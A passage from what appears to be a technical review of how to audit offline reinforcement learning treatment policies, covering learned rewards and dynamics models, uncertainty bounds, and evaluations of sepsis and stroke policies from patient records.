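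The designed reward was a poor guide to the human score. For the four patients, the correlation between the two across policies ranged from −0.28 to −0.60. With only six policies per patient, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, but taken at face value, they mean that policies with higher designed rewards tended to have lower human scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the designed rewards being penalties, but negative rewards alone would not explain it, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation.

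The second test used records from 1,288 students who worked through 12 problems with a tutoring program. The designed reward counted correct answers, the human score was the improvement between two exams, and the correlation between them was below 0.2 in every year. The researchers used four years of records to estimate the results of four policies that the university ran in the fifth. With importance sampling, dividing up the score reduced the average error to 0.57, from 0.70 and 0.77 with two simpler methods. The rank correlation with the true results rose to 0.8, from 0.47 and 0.40. But the policy that the new method ranked first was slightly worse on average than the simpler methods' choices.

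These tests are valuable because they compare estimates with what happened to people. They provide little evidence about danger, though, because clinicians had screened the stimulation policies and limited the strength of stimulation to a safe range, and a departmental committee oversaw the tutoring program. Dividing a rating among steps also requires a guess. Many divisions add up to the same total, but they may give different values to a policy that combines the steps in a new way.

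### Checking a reward requires a dynamics model

Another way to audit a learned reward is to measure its distance from a trusted one. An earlier method, EPIC, removes differences that do not affect the best policy, such as the Φ terms above, and then computes a correlation between the two rewards. It evaluates both rewards on movements between arbitrary pairs of states, even when those movements are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward for that movement is likely to be arbitrary, because nothing like it appears in the training data.

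DARD, an alternative to EPIC, draws the next states from a dynamics model, so it mostly evaluates movements that could happen. It was tested on a simulated robot arm with two learned rewards, one from scores and the other from comparisons. Policies trained on the first earned an average return of 82, about as much as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the second earned only 33. With data from random actions, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ordered them correctly, with the worse reward at 0.064 and the better one at 0.050.

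DARD still ordered the two rewards correctly when a learned model replaced the true dynamics. But with data from an expert policy, the worse reward's distance fell from 0.251 to 0.210 because errors in the predicted states made it look more accurate than it was. The method also assumes that the dynamics will not change, and it ignores the scale of a reward, so it cannot confirm that an estimated level of harm is correct. A hospital may have no trusted reward to compare against, and could then only measure how much two candidate rewards differ.

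### Splitting the error

The same dependence appears in the error of the final estimate. Let r and P be the true reward and dynamics, r̂ and P̂ the learned ones, and V(r,P) the agent's value under a given pair. Then

V(r,P) − V(r̂,P̂) = [V(r,P) − V(r̂,P)] + [V(r̂,P) − V(r̂,P̂)]

The first bracket is the reward error, summed over the states the agent would actually visit. The second is the dynamics error, measured using the learned reward. An auditor cannot compute the reward error from r̂ alone, because the states the agent would visit depend on the unknown dynamics.

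*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) expresses a policy's value as the sum of r(s,a) × f(s,a) over all states and actions, where r is the reward and f is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The dynamics determine f. Because r and f are multiplied, an error in the learned reward changes the effect of an error in the dynamics model, and vice versa.

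In the dosing example, the bold agent would injure 38% of its patients, and an injury scores 100 points below full recovery. Suppose the dynamics model predicts injury in 2% of patients and the learned reward scores an injury only 20 points below full recovery. The estimated loss is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points per patient, while the true loss is 0.38 × 100 = 38 points.

Now suppose two teams check the estimate separately. One asks doctors to rescore the simulated episodes and finds an error of 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points. The other learns the true injury rate but keeps the learned reward, and finds an error of 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points. Together they find 8.8 of the 37.6 points of error. The remaining 28.8 points, which neither team could find alone, come from injuries that the simulation left out and that the learned reward would have scored too mildly.

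*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* extends the simulation lemma to cover both errors. If the learned reward is off by ε_r per step on average, the predicted probabilities are off by ε in total variation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in value is at most

ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

The second term is the classic bound for the dynamics alone. With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, it is 99 points, and the reward error adds only 1, because an error in scoring one step does not affect later steps. An auditor still can't neglect the reward, because both errors are averaged over the states the agent would visit, where ε_r may be far larger than in the logs.

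The paper also gives a version of the bound that uses the average error in the logged data, multiplied by a constant that grows as coverage worsens. The bold agent's largest weight is about a million, so even a tiny error in the logs would make this bound useless.

In one set of experiments, the researchers learned both rewards and dynamics for four simulated control tasks. Policies trained entirely in their simulator came close to the best possible performance in all four, while policies trained in a conventionally learned simulator failed in three. But the researchers had collected a million steps in the true environment, seeking out situations where the simulator was wrong, which a hospital could not do with patients.

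### An example with both quantities uncertain

Suppose an auditor thinks that an agent's probability of harm is about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the harm costs about 10 units, with a standard deviation of 5. These standard deviations describe epistemic uncertainty. The expected loss per patient is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 if the two are independent. For independent quantities, the variance of the product is

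0.02² × 5² + 10² × 0.01² + 0.01² × 5² = 0.0225

so the standard deviation is 0.15. If the auditor treated the cost as known, it would be only 0.10.

If the two are correlated, the expected loss also changes, to 0.20 plus their covariance. At a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.04. The table also gives the 95th percentile of the loss, assuming both quantities are roughly normally distributed.

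| Treatment of uncertainty | Expected loss | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probability is uncertain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Both uncertain, independent | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Both uncertain, correlation 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

A more cautious auditor might take each quantity at two standard deviations above its mean, which gives 0.04 × 20 = 0.80. How pessimistic this estimate is depends on the correlation between the two quantities. If they were independent, the chance that both are at least that high would be about one in 1,900. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be about one in 100.

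### Why the errors may go together

A positive correlation is plausible because both models often learn from the same records. If the records contain few long courses of intensive treatment, the dynamics model is trained on little evidence of organ damage, and assessors have seen few cases that show how badly it affects patients. If both models extrapolate from milder cases, they will underestimate both how often organ damage occurs and how much it harms patients.

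Errors in the dynamics model can also cause errors in the reward model's scores. The reward model scores the states that the dynamics model produces, and its scores may be arbitrary when those states are unrealistic. Training makes this worse because it favours policies for which the dynamics model overstates the chance of a good outcome and the reward model overstates its value.

Some algorithms try to detect where the learned reward is unreliable. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an ensemble in which each network predicts both the next state and the reward. It measures uncertainty by the range of the predictions, assuming that the networks will disagree about rewards where the data contain little information. As with dynamics models, this assumption fails if all the networks extend the same wrong pattern.

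An auditor usually cannot measure the correlation in the missing situations, where it matters most, because that would require outcomes and human judgements from those situations. A sensible alternative is to report the result for a range of correlations. In the example, the expected loss is between 0.15 and 0.25 whatever the correlation is, but the upper percentiles vary much more.

### Sampling both together

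The most direct way to combine uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics is to put one probability distribution over both. The auditor draws a reward and a dynamics model together, computes the agent's value under that pair, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the loss exceeds a limit estimates the probability that the true loss exceeds it. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a distribution captures everything known about the problem, subject to the form chosen for the model. If that form cannot represent damage after the eighth treatment, no draw will include that damage.

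Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use a finite list of scenarios, each with its own costs, transition probabilities and weight. They look for the policy with the lowest value-at-risk across these scenarios. They do not assume that costs and transitions are independent, so harm can be both frequent and severe in the same scenario. They apply the method to stocking relief supplies in a slow disaster such as a famine, where both demand and costs are hard to predict.

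An auditor with a fixed agent has the easier task of computing the expected loss in each scenario and sorting the results to find a percentile. That percentile describes the average loss per patient, so to learn about rare harm, the auditor would have to score each episode by whether the harm occurred, as before.

The learned dynamics should also vary from draw to draw. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy's value depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, so even unbiased estimates of these probabilities give a biased estimate of the value. Suppose the per-step chance of death is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average chance of death over ten steps is about 9.1%, but an auditor who used the average per-step chance of 1% would get 9.6%.

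### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed choosing policies by a percentile instead of an average. The journal version is *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010). The percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the highest floor y such that

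P(value of π ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the uncertain reward or dynamics. With δ = 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that the policy's average return is at least y, if the distribution describing the uncertainty is right.

Delage and Mannor treated uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions separately. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the transitions are known and the rewards are Gaussian, because a policy's value is then a weighted sum of Gaussian rewards and so is itself Gaussian. If that value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its 95% floor is μ − 1.645σ.

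Suppose each standard treatment is worth exactly 1 point. The value of an intensive treatment is uncertain, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is the same at every step. The number of intensive treatments a policy gives then determines its floor.

| Policy | Intensive treatments | Mean value | Standard deviation | 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8.7 |
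| Cautious agent | 3 | 13 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Bold agent | 8 | 18 | 8 | 4.8 |

The bold agent has the best average value but the worst lower bound. The calculation is this simple only because the number of treatments is known. When the dynamics are also uncertain, the value is a sum of products of uncertain quantities and is no longer Gaussian.

The NP-hardness mainly affects a developer searching for the best policy. An auditor who only evaluates one agent can estimate its floor by sampling.

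### Crossed ensembles

With neural networks, sampling from a full joint distribution is often impractical, and an ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. The auditor might train five dynamics models and five reward models, then estimate the agent's value under all 25 pairs. More human judgements would help reduce the uncertainty if the estimates vary mainly with the reward model, and more patient records would help if they vary mainly with the dynamics model.

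Pairing every reward model with every dynamics model treats their errors as independent. In the example above, this would tend to give a 95th percentile of 0.48 even if the right figure were 0.63. The auditor can retain some of the correlation by drawing several random samples of patients, training one reward model and one dynamics model on each, and pairing only the models trained on the same sample. This captures errors due to which patients happened to be in the records, but not errors that every pair shares.

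An estimate of uncertainty can easily omit the reward. *MOBODY* (2025), a method for transferring policies between environments with different dynamics, learns its reward from data, but its uncertainty penalty is based only on disagreement among seven models of the next state.

### Worst cases over separate sets

A robust analysis doesn't need a joint distribution over rewards and dynamics. The auditor builds a set of plausible rewards and a set of plausible dynamics, then finds the combination under which the agent does worst. If each set has a 97.5% chance of containing the truth, there is at least a 95% chance that both do, even if errors in the two sets are correlated. So with at least 95% confidence, the agent's true value is no lower than its value in the worst case.

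Zhan and colleagues do this with preferences. Their reward set contains every reward that explains the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one does, and they build a similar set for the dynamics. They then look for the policy that does best in its worst case across both sets. Finding it exactly is computationally hard in general, so they suggest a practical approximation.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the method subtracts the value of a reference policy. With the clinicians as the reference, it could support a claim that an agent is better than current care by some margin, but not that the agent meets an absolute limit on harm. Zhan and colleagues also prove that learning from comparisons of whole episodes can require stronger coverage than learning from step-by-step rewards, and the clinicians' records do not provide that coverage for the bold agent.

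The worst case over a set of plausible dynamics can be much too pessimistic. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) proves that a set with a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics is sufficient but not necessary for a 95% floor. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a single decision that leads to one of two good outcomes worth 0.25 or, in about 5% of cases, to a bad one worth −1. The expected value is 0.19. The paper reports an 80% floor of 0.17 when computed directly (the exact figure is about 0.15), but only 0.025 from the worst case in a standard 80% set. That set allows for errors in every direction, including shifts between the two good outcomes that don't affect the value. The paper also shows that such sets can grow with the number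 of states. Its method reduces the problem but assumes that the reward is known.

Limiting how many estimates can be wrong at once can make the worst case milder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which rewards and transitions may differ from their estimates in only a limited number of states. Finding the best policy that always takes the same action in a given state is NP-hard even if only one final reward can be wrong. The limit would be hard to justify for the bold agent, since many of the estimates that matter for its patients could be wrong together.

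### How little recent work treats both

Most recent methods still account for uncertainty in either the dynamics or the reward, but not both. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) averages over uncertainty in the dynamics model. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) takes the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), each of 100 networks predicts both the next state and the reward, but the theoretical analysis assumes that all the networks share one reward.

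A few papers combine learned rewards with learned dynamics. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has people compare simulated episodes and bounds the resulting policy's error by the sum of a reward term and a transition term. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a policy and the dynamics from expert demonstrations, then uses these estimates to build a set of plausible policies. It then learns preferences while the agent is acting, which is too late for an audit before deployment.

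*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows for some false preference labels and adds a separate confidence set for the dynamics. The set limits the total difference between the predicted and observed probabilities to

√(2L/N)

where N is the number of times the records contain that action in that state at that step, and L grows with the number of states. In the dosing example, with 100,000 episodes and the treatment count as the state, L is about 28. Any decision with 14 or fewer records is then entirely unrestricted, because the formula gives at least 2, the largest difference possible. The algorithm also plans with an optimistic choice from the set, which suits an agent that is still exploring, whereas a safety audit would need a pessimistic one.

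All of these methods are for training policies. None gives an interval for a fixed agent's risk that accounts for uncertainty in both the reward and the dynamics and has been checked against what happened after deployment. Gao and colleagues came closest by comparing estimates of a human score with real results, but their estimates were single numbers with no bound on the error.

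## How have estimates from patient records held up?

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Its developers estimated that its choices were reliably better on average than clinicians'. Later studies found that similar calculations could also favour random treatment or no treatment.

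### The AI Clinician's estimate

The developers learned the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one Boston hospital, recorded in the MIMIC-III database. They described each patient with 48 variables in each four-hour interval and grouped these descriptions into 750 states. At each interval the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

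They estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap. To avoid giving zero weight to nearly every patient, they evaluated a softened version of the policy that followed the recommendation 99% of the time. This helps only to a limited extent, because the remaining 1% is split among 24 other actions. A single treatment decision that differs from the recommendation therefore typically makes a patient's weight over 2,000 times smaller.

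The developers trained 500 versions of the policy and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest 95% lower bound on held-out Boston patients. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

If a typical stay lasts 13 intervals, as in similar data, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% who died in the test hospitals. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, so the policy would have to prevent almost nine deaths in ten. The developers noted that all efforts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

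The result also depended on the model of the clinicians' behaviour. When the developers fitted that model in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. As simpler evidence, they reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the AI's recommendations. They wrote that the system would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

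### Few patients match the policy

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined a similar policy on MIMIC-III data in the same year. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, and only those patients counted toward the estimate. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, because longer stays involve more decisions at which the doctor could depart from the policy. Even if none of the 25 had died, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 11%, and it would be weak evidence about patients with longer stays.

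A policy that stays close to medical practice does not fully solve the problem. The number of matching patients rose to only 167 for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action.

Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. Only untreated patients match this policy, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when their risk is low. Reweighting cannot correct this bias if the records contain no very sick patients who went untreated.

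Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match the recommendations. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses and found the expected U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the two matched. Recommending random doses or no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses given. The plot therefore mainly showed that patients on high doses were more likely to die.

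The learned policy was unstable. When the researchers regrouped the patients into 100 states from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. An estimate for one version is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both come from the same data and algorithm.

### Choosing an estimator

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared ways of ranking learned healthcare policies. Rankings from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) had a correlation of 0.89 with the true order, while rankings from the values that learning algorithms assigned to their own policies had a correlation below 0.3. This is good evidence for using FQE to choose candidate policies, but not for trusting FQE's value estimates.

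Three years later, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, varying the estimator and the reward. They included deliberately naive policies because an estimator that rates such a policy above clinicians is probably faulty. The table shows some of their results for a reward based on an early-warning score of patients' risk. Higher values are better, and the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39. DQN, CQL, IQL and BCQ are algorithms for learning policies.

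| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

With weighted importance sampling, random treatment scored higher than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies. Adding a bootstrap to the same estimator lowered random treatment's score to −4.40, almost the same as the clinicians' average. Giving everyone the maximum dose ranked second to last among these seven policies with one of these estimators and second with the other. Taken at face value, the doubly robust estimates are far higher for every policy than for the clinicians, including the policy that withholds all drugs.

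DQN did best in both columns, but its choices rarely matched the clinicians', with an agreement score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its importance-sampling estimate therefore probably depends on very few patients.

In recent sepsis studies, different estimators still give different answers. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, on a score where lower is better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator that allows for treatments missing from the records gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. We cannot tell from the records which estimator is right, because doctors decided who received fluid, and patients who always received it may have been sicker than those who never did.

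*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both FQE and a doubly robust method to evaluate a policy that uses a language model. Both calculations use the same target probabilities, which the researchers adjusted to keep the policy close to recorded practice. The estimates therefore describe the adjusted policy and would not apply to a hospital that ran the policy without this adjustment.

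### Filling in treatments that nobody gave

A benchmark can hide the same gap in the data. ICU-Sepsis is a simulated decision process built from MIMIC-III, in which researchers can calculate any policy's value exactly. This required its designers to decide what happens after an action that the records do not support in a given state. By default, such an action has the average effect of the supported actions.

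*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) shows how much the estimates depend on the rule for unsupported actions. Under the default rule, random treatment has an estimated value of 0.780 and the clinicians' policy 0.782. If an unsupported action ends the episode instead, random treatment has a value of 0.008 and the clinicians' policy 0.416. Neither rule is based on evidence about what the unsupported treatments would do.

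The paper proposes reporting a range for each policy's value and certifying one policy as better only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Even clinicians' treatment cannot be certified as better than random treatment by this standard, because in the figures above the clinicians' lower limit is 0.416 and the upper limit for random treatment is 0.780.

### A stroke study with 44,894 patients

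A larger study tested whether an apparent gain would hold up under further checks. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined which drugs doctors should prescribe to prevent clots after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. It used a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after new national guidelines took effect in 2018. Doctors made two decisions for each patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six options each time.

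The standard reward was based mainly on disability after three months, measured from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). This score was divided by 6 and made negative, so less disability gave a higher reward. The reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery.

Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithms using the same reward, and none showed a gain over doctors. FQE was unavailable for one family. The study used 14 rewards but tested the most important ones with only one algorithm, CQL. The table shows FQE's estimates of how much better the learned policy was than the doctors' choices.

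| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard three-month reward | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Baseline prognosis removed from the final score, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Baseline prognosis removed from the final score but not the penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Baseline prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
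| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year disability with baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The standard reward gave a p-value of 0.048, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.0002. When Rhee removed baseline prognosis from both parts of the reward, the p-value rose to 0.291.

The p-values come from 15 training runs on overlapping groups of patients, so they partly reflect how much the training varies and may understate how much the result would change with new patients. The gains were also small. Researchers commonly treat one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units, as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of that.

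Importance sampling was useless here even though each patient had only two decisions. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. With two decisions, a weight that large means the fitted model of doctors' behaviour gave at least one action a probability below about one in 30 million. Since a doctor did take that action, the model was probably wrong for that patient.

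Across about 450 training runs, the learning algorithms assigned their own policies values 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates. Choosing whatever has the highest estimated value causes this overestimation, and FQE avoids part of it by fitting a new function to a fixed policy. Rhee notes that the AI Clinician paper and two other highly cited studies reported large gains without including FQE.

### Confounding carried by the reward

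Rhee attributes the vanishing gain to "reward-embedded confounding". The final disability score depends on both how ill the patient was on arrival and how well the treatment worked, and FQE may fail to separate the two.

Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of mild and severe cases. Mild cases score 90 on average and severe cases 40, whether they get intensive or standard treatment. Doctors give intensive treatment to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so patients on intensive treatment average 50 and patients on standard treatment average 80. A perfect model would attribute the whole gap to severity. If the fitted model attributes only two-thirds of it to severity, standard treatment still appears 10 points better. A policy that never uses intensive treatment would then appear 5 points better than the doctors, who use it half the time.

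To remove this effect, Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's disability from 743 characteristics that did not include treatment. The model explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then subtracted its prediction from each patient's actual result. In the example, subtracting 90 from each mild case and 40 from each severe one would leave an average of zero under both treatments.

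This subtraction lowers each patient's score by the same amount whichever policy treats that patient, so with perfect evaluation it could not change the estimated gain of one fixed policy over another. If the estimate changes substantially, FQE has probably failed to separate severity from treatment in at least one of the two calculations.

Rhee's comparison falls short of this ideal case because the adjusted reward also drops the separate terms for death and very good recovery, and the learned policy can change with the reward. These differences could explain some of the change in the estimates. The sign of the estimated gain is also unstable. Removing baseline prognosis from only the final score moved the gain from +0.0101 to −0.0065, a shift more than twice as large as the net change after both adjustments. The study is therefore strong evidence that the original gain was unreliable, but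 weaker evidence that the true gain is exactly zero.

### Why an E-value missed it

Researchers often use an E-value to judge whether an unrecorded factor could explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding introduced it in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a treatment appears to double the chance of recovery, the E-value is about 3.4. A hidden factor could explain away the whole effect only if it were associated with both the treatment and recovery by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each. A large E-value suggests that only a very strong hidden factor could account for the result.

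An E-value measures a result's robustness only to factors missing from the analysis. Rhee's gain of 0.0101 seems very robust by this measure, with an E-value of 18.37, but the analysis had not fully separated the effect of severity, which was in the records, from that of treatment.

Another problem with this E-value is that Rhee used a non-standard conversion, RR = exp(gain / standard error), because a difference in policy value is not a risk ratio. Four times as many patients would typically halve the standard error and so square the risk ratio, even though hidden factors would be no weaker. Other reasonable choices of standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302 for the same gain. Rhee describes these values as approximate upper bounds, and a regulator should not read them as a measure of safety.

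### How far the stroke result extends

Rhee checked the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning. One compared separate outcome models for patients who received statins and those who did not. Removing baseline prognosis reduced the apparent benefit by 75%, and by 90% among patients who had a realistic chance of receiving either treatment. The small remaining benefit was statistically significant. A direct analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes in any of three treatment comparisons.

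The adjustment may have removed some real benefit along with the bias. Rhee estimated that it could remove up to 27% of a treatment effect. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a difference that matters to patients.

The setting also left little for a learned policy to improve. All the patients came from one registry of large hospitals that mostly followed the guidelines, and 98.3% of patient features stayed essentially the same between the two decisions. The only clinical measurement that could change was missing for about 80% of patients. The result therefore doesn't show that learned policies would fail in intensive care, where patients change hourly and doctors disagree more.

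An average gain was also the wrong measure for a safety audit. The learned policy broke guideline rules in 6% of its recommendations before a filter corrected them, for example by recommending only antiplatelet drugs for patients with an irregular heartbeat who need anticoagulants. The main danger of stronger anti-clotting treatment is bleeding, and the records lacked the repeated blood tests that a hospital would need to monitor that risk.

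### Bounds for factors that nobody recorded

Sepsis records raise a harder problem, because important reasons for treatment are often missing. For example, doctors may stop treatment when they judge that a patient cannot recover. The AI Clinician's developers wanted to exclude such patients because these decisions no longer aim at survival. The records did not mark them clearly, so the developers excluded patients who died soon after data collection ended and whose vasopressors had been stopped. This rule could also exclude patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early, which would make stopping it look safer than it is.

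A sensitivity analysis calculates how much an estimate could change if hidden factors of a given strength had influenced treatment. A common version assumes that a patient's true odds of receiving a treatment differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of Λ. Suppose doctors treat 200 of 1,000 similar patients intensively, and 20 of the 200 die. If there is no hidden factor, each of the 200 represents five patients, and 10% of the 1,000 would die if all were treated intensively.

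The estimated odds of treatment are 1 to 4, so if Λ is 2, the true odds for any one patient could be as low as 1 to 8 or as high as 1 to 2. A treated patient could then represent as few as three patients or as many as nine. The 20 deaths could represent 60 to 180 deaths per 1,000, a death rate of 6% to 18%.

These ranges multiply over a sequence of decisions. For the bold dosing agent, the correct weight for an episode with eight intensive treatments and two standard ones could be about 160 times the calculated one, even with Λ at 2. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops a version of this analysis for fitted Q-iteration, a relative of FQE that also searches for a good policy. It applies the method to MIMIC-III sepsis data, where doctors probably used information that the database lacks. The method assumes that the recorded states still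 behave like a Markov process, which a lasting hidden factor such as frailty could violate.

An auditor cannot determine the right value of Λ from the records. The auditor can remove a known variable, such as age, measure how much the odds of treatment change, and then ask doctors whether any missing factor could matter more. The reliability of the resulting range depends on the doctors' answer.

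Another approach tests the policy's behaviour without estimating outcomes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that FQE cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in controlled ways and comparing the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. For example, a policy that reduces vasopressors as blood pressure falls would deserve investigation. Hidden factors do not distort this test, because it uses no recorded outcomes. The test can reveal a dangerous pattern but cannot estimate how many patients the policy would harm.

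### A stronger case: when to start vasopressin

Estimates from records are more convincing when the policy changes one familiar decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) looked for the best time to add vasopressin in patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low despite fluids. Doctors usually give these patients norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin later.

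The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on about 10,000 others, most of them from outside datasets covering more than 200 US hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. The researchers used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). After adjustment for other differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If the death rate were otherwise 30%, those lower odds would correspond to a rate of about 26%.

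The evidence for earlier vasopressin is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician. The size of the estimated improvement is plausible, doctors already use the drug often, and the finding was consistent across the outside datasets. Deciding when to start a drug is also simpler than choosing one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. But testing in many hospitals does not remove a bias they share. If doctors everywhere tend to delay vasopressin in patients with some unrecorded problem, early treatment will look beneficial in every dataset. The result is a good reason for a hospital to run a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, but a weaker reason to adopt the rule without one.

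Newer sepsis studies also look for harm to some patients that an average might hide. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates the value of an AI's recommendations on 6,928 held-out patients, using weighted importance sampling with 10,000 bootstrap samples. It also compares patients with and without severe organ failure, and cases with many or few plausible treatments. These comparisons are useful for safety, but each subgroup has fewer matching patients.

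### Adding expert guesses to the records

If the records lack a treatment, an auditor can ask experts what would probably have happened had a patient received it. Researchers call these answers counterfactual annotations. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), Tang and Wiens proposed a way to use them. Adding the answers as extra patients would distort the mix of situations in the data, so their method divides each recorded decision's weight between what happened and what the expert predicts.

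The annotations may be wrong. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for single decisions and combines annotations with a doubly robust estimator. When annotations are imperfect, it recommends using them to train the model that predicts outcomes but not in the importance-sampling correction, so that the correction still relies on what happened to real patients.

Experts' time is expensive, so Mandyam and other colleagues later used language models to predict how patients' measurements would change under different treatments. The predictions improved most of their estimates, but after a certain point more annotations didn't help.

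Annotations are dangerous in a safety audit because they increase the apparent coverage without adding any observed outcomes. If an auditor asked a language model about thousands of patients receiving nine or ten intensive treatments, the bold agent's ESS would rise sharply and the confidence interval would be narrow. But the interval would be wrong if the model missed organ damage that begins at the ninth treatment. It is safer to use annotations to find disagreements that doctors should investigate than to substitute them for patients in an upper bound on harm.

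### Tests on patients

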